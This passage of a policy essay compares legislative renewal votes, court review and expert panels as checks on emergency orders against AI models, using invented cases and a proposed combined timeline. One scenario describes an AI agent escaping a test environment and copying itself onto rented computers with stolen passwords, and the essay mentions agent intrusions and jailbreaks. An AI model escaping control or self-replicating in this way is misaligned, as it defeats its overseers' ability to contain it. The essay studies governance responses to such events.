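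The replacement law should be based on the danger that remains, without presuming that officials should keep powers they have become used to. A review after two or three years would be sensible, though the French and American examples suggest that legislators will often make the powers permanent then. An independent report on how officials had used each power would at least better inform that decision.

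### Ending too early

Some emergencies do end too soon. Denver lifted its restrictions on public gatherings around Armistice Day, 11 November 1918, when influenza deaths had been falling, and within weeks deaths climbed to a second peak. Similarly, Gruetzemacher warns against relaxing containment of an escaped model while dormant copies remain.

How much harm this mistake does depends on whether the government can reverse it. If a model returns to service and misbehaves, officials can have it offline again within hours, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. A slightly early restart is therefore tolerable, especially for a small group of users whose activity the developer records. But nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, or the deletion of the logs and model copies that investigators would need to work out what happened. A company might be glad to delete those records and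 copies on the day an order ends.

Restrictions should therefore be lifted in order of how easily officials could reimpose them, starting with the easiest. Vetted users can regain access first, and the public later. The duty to preserve evidence should outlast the emergency by a fixed period, such as a year, because it places little burden on the company. The temporary ban on publishing weights should apply however the emergency ends, not only after a failed renewal vote.

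## How do the three checks perform on the same AI emergencies?

A renewal vote, a court and an expert panel can each end an emergency order, but at different times and for different reasons. The four invented cases below show where each one works and where it fails. In every case an official issues an order on day 0, and each check operates alone, in a strong but practical form:

- The renewal vote follows Ackerman's timetable, in a chamber of 100 members where the governing party has 55 seats. The order needs a simple majority by day 7, 60 votes by day 68, 70 by day 129 and 80 by day 191.
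- The court receives the government's evidence by day 2. It rules on whether the order is legal by day 7 and on whether it is proportionate by day 14. Few courts work this fast today.
- The panel consists of independent specialists who already have security clearances. The order lapses unless they certify the danger by day 7 and again every two months.

### An agent that spreads within hours

An AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and uses stolen passwords to copy itself onto rented computers. If the number of copies doubles every four hours, one copy becomes 64 after one day and more than 250,000 after three. Waiting 12 hours for a meeting would mean eight times as many copies.

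| | Vote | Court | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | None yet | Has the evidence, no ruling | Can advise on containment |
| Day 14 | Approved on day 7, almost unanimously | Order upheld, with access restored for hospitals cut off by mistake | Certified on day 7 |
| Day 60 | Needs 60 votes in eight days | No further role unless someone sues | Preparing its second finding |
| Month 8 | Ended by day 191, unless 80 members are still worried | No further role | Ended once the searches are convincing |

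In the first three days, the outcome depends on whether an official can give an order that works, not on any of the three checks, and the official may not know whom to order. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in July without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House, would require each order to name a developer. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with that developer, but probably not a cloud company that had unknowingly rented computers to an escaped agent.

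Some proposals would fill this gap. Perez wants officials to be able to order a stop at the infrastructure level. TechRound reported that a proposed British amendment would cover data centers, give their operators notice where possible, and let them challenge an order in the High Court. After the July breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add model containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

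A lack of legal power may not be the main problem. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the study kept, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where someone could have stopped it, those involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, and those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority. The figures are rough because they rely on the models' classifications, but they suggest that shutdown tools and drills would do more against a spreading agent than any of the three checks.

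The checks matter more later in an emergency, when officials may stop searching too soon. A few quiet weeks prove little unless the government knows how good its search is. A panel can find out how good the search is, whereas legislators who have heard nothing for six weeks may assume that the danger has passed.

### A dangerous test result, with no harm yet

A developer plans to release a model in two weeks. A test suggests that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the official bars the release. A government laboratory then gets the same result with a different test. Nothing else happens for eight months, and the danger stays the same.

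| | Vote | Court | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | None yet | Has the evidence, no ruling | Running the second test |
| Day 14 | Approved 55–45 on day 7 | Upheld, but the developer may use the model for safety research | Certified on day 7 |
| Day 60 | Needs five opposition votes in eight days | No change | Preparing its second finding |
| Month 8 | Ended on day 68, 129 or 191, unless 80 members support it | Still in force | In force on a fourth certificate |

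The vote does worst here, because the threshold rises while the danger stays the same. The panel tracks the danger better, but giving it a veto at the start is risky, since the result may depend on who sits on it. And if the panel keeps certifying the emergency, nine unelected people will decide for years whether a company can sell its product.

The AI Kill Switch Act could not be used to declare this emergency, because its draft in the U.S. House of Representatives excludes what happens in structured testing. The FRONTIER Act could be, if the danger were large and imminent enough. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer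 it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would have no deadline for responding.

A danger like this eventually needs an ordinary law, which may not come quickly. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A false alarm

Suppose hackers break into several water utilities. The utilities' records seem to show that a popular chatbot planned the attack, so the official takes the chatbot offline. The hackers actually used a different model and forged the records. The suspension costs the company and its customers a combined $100 million a day.

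| | Loss if the order still stands | Vote | Court | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | $0.3 billion | None yet | Has the evidence, no ruling | Comparing the utilities' records with the company's |
| Day 14 | $1.4 billion | Approved on day 7 by frightened members | Ends the order, if its expert spots the forgery | Ended the order on day 7 |
| Day 60 | $6 billion | Likely to fail on day 68 | Ended | Ended |
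| Month 8 | About $24 billion | Ended | Ended | Ended |

The panel does best because a test can settle the question. The June order also raised a question that a test could settle, since Anthropic said other models could reproduce the jailbreak. The panel would fail if the government withheld the utilities' records, or if members who worked for rivals were slow to clear a competitor.

Members can vote to end the order on day 7, but they have no reason to, because they have seen only the forged records. Waiting until day 68 would cost $6.1 billion more than the panel's decision.

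Compensation is also hard to design here. If the government paid only when officials had acted without evidence, nobody would be paid, because the records looked genuine. The model bill announced by the Center for AI Policy (2025) would compensate innocent parties, and Ackerman would pay people in full for time spent in emergency detention. A capped fund for small customers would be a reasonable compromise, since they had no part in the dispute and the company can absorb losses more easily than they can.

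### A pretext

A developer has refused to let the military use its models for surveillance. The government declares an emergency, citing secret intelligence that foreign spies have access to the models. It suspends the developer's models for everyone except the armed forces but does not restrict rival models. The intelligence is real but weak, and officials would have ignored it if it had concerned another company.

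| | Vote | Court | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | None yet | Has the secret file, no ruling | Reading the file |
| Day 14 | Approved 55–45 on day 7 | Strikes down the military exemption, leaves the suspension | Certified on day 7, with doubts |
| Day 60 | Needs five opposition votes in eight days | Fuller ruling pending | Asking for proof of access |
| Month 8 | Ended on day 68 | Probably ended, if the judges see the double standard | Ended on day 68 |

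The rising vote requirement is the strongest protection here because the governing party can't renew the order alone, but it works only if the opposition dislikes the government more than it dislikes the company. In March 2024 the House of Representatives passed its bill to force the sale of TikTok by 352 votes to 65. That was 84% of the votes cast, more than Ackerman's highest step requires. A company that both parties distrust could not rely on the rising vote requirement.

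Judges and specialists are weaker checks when the evidence is in a secret file. An AI specialist can say whether the model is more dangerous than its rivals, but not whether an informant is telling the truth. If the official who issued the order also chose the panel, the panel might certify the emergency every time. Even when the checks work, the company loses customers for 68 days, and many will not come back.

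Emergency powers over electricity show how this can happen without an obvious abuse. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Emergency Response* page lists two orders of 30 June 2026 to prevent blackouts in hot weather. Four days earlier, the department announced an order to keep coal-fired power running in Colorado and described the order as saving "affordable, beautiful, clean coal generation". *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a Harvard paper, finds that using the energy emergency to override planned plant closures differs significantly from past practice and is legally questionable. The department can renew these orders without a vote, just as the Commerce Secretary could under the FRONTIER Act.

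### The checks compared

The ratings below are judgments from the four cases.

| | Growing vote | Court review | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a week | Two weeks at best, usually months | A day to a week, if members are cleared in advance |
| Access to evidence | Whatever the government shares | Can demand the government's file | Can test the model itself, but cannot judge intelligence sources |
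| Resistance to capture | Good against one party, poor against a company with enough friends | Good, though judges defer on secret evidence | Depends on who appoints the members |
| Protection against false alarms | Poor for the first two months | Fair | Good where a test can settle the matter |
| Protection against missed emergencies | None, and may end a real emergency early | None | Good, if the panel can force an official to decide |
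| Power to end the emergency | Strong, for any reason | Strong, but only if the order is unlawful | Strong with a veto, otherwise weak |

No check is best in every row, which is the main argument for combining them. Several published proposals combine two. The FRONTIER Act has expert referral and court review but no vote by Congress. Ackerman's proposal has the growing vote, with courts as a backstop, but no expert panel. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a safety board, advised by a scientific group, that could order shutdowns. Few laws deal with what happens after a stop. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could run again.

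### One combined sequence

The sequence below is an illustration that uses all three checks.

| Day | Step | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One official, named in the law, issues an order for up to 14 days. It can suspend named models and make cloud companies cut off named accounts. | No emergency begins, though the panel can demand a decision |
| 2 | The government gives its evidence to the court, the panel and a cleared committee of legislators | The order lapses |
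| 7 | The panel publishes its finding and the court rules on legality. If the panel finds no danger, the official has 48 hours to lift the order or publish reasons for keeping it. | A narrow order continues until day 14 |
| 14 | The legislature votes by simple majority and the court rules on proportionality | Without a majority, the order lapses |
| 74, then every 60 days | The panel makes a fresh finding and the legislature votes again | The order lapses |
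| 194 | The legislature votes on a bill to handle the danger by ordinary law | No renewal until it does |

The votes needed for renewal would depend on both the powers and the panel's finding.

| Power | Panel certifies the danger | Panel does not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a named model or limit its users | Simple majority | 60% |
| Suspend a whole class of models | 60% | Order lapses |
| Operate a company's systems | Two-thirds, including before first use | Not allowed |

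If renewing a single suspension always took 60% of the vote, the order against the dangerous model would end while the danger remained, but a simple majority would let a party with 55 seats keep a company it disliked off the market forever. The panel's finding helps distinguish a real danger from a pretext. Because that role also makes the panel a bigger target for political pressure, opposition leaders and a science academy should appoint some of its members.

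Under this sequence, the order against the spreading agent takes effect immediately and covers the cloud companies. The dangerous model stays suspended on 55 votes as long as the panel certifies the danger, while the legislature works on a permanent rule. Broader powers end on day 254 even if that bill fails. The false alarm ends by day 9 and costs $0.9 billion if the official accepts the panel's finding. It ends on day 14 if the court or the legislature has to step in.

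The pretext gets the worst result. It would survive the first vote and last until day 74, when the panel would refuse a second certificate and the government would be five votes short. The sequence would remove part of the motive, because suspensions would apply to the armed forces on the same terms as everyone else, but it would not stop a government from hurting a company for two and a half months.

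### Is it too slow, or too easy to block?

The first order needs only one signature, so the later steps can't delay it. But they could distract the people running the response, who would have two days to prepare a file while an agent was still spreading. The law should therefore ask only for the evidence the official relied on when signing, which already exists. If legislators could not meet by day 14, a small standing committee like Germany's could vote in their place.

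The worry about vetoes is more serious, because adding them ends more justified orders as well as more unjustified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel, a court and a legislature can each end an order alone, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a justified order and a 50% chance of ending an unjustified one. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 27% of justified orders end too soon and 12.5% of unjustified orders survive, compared with 10% and 50% under a single check.

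In practice their mistakes would be related, because all three would start from the government's file, and forged records could fool them all. Evidence from the company, victims and cloud providers would therefore help more than a fourth check. The sequence also limits the effect of a veto. The panel alone cannot end the suspension of a single model, so only the official, a court or the legislature can. If one of them ends it wrongly, the temporary ban on publishing the weights still applies, and the government can act again on new evidence, though it cannot simply reissue the old order. The FRONTIER Act similarly bars a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

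### Will governments use another law?

Officials who are blocked from using one legal power will probably use another if they can, as happened when replacement tariffs followed the Supreme Court's ruling. The FRONTIER Act's ban on other routes might not stop an official who gave a different reason.

A stronger rule would apply the sequence to any federal order that took a frontier model away from ordinary domestic users for more than 14 days, whichever statute the order cited. Under that rule, the June order would have needed a majority in Congress by 26 June. But a president would have to sign the rule into law, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto.

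Even that rule would miss informal pressure, such as the request that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, because there was no order to review. The FRONTIER Act covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request, and it lets the developer sue. But a company that has just agreed to a request in order to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue. Requiring officials to report each request to Congress within three days would not depend on the company complaining.
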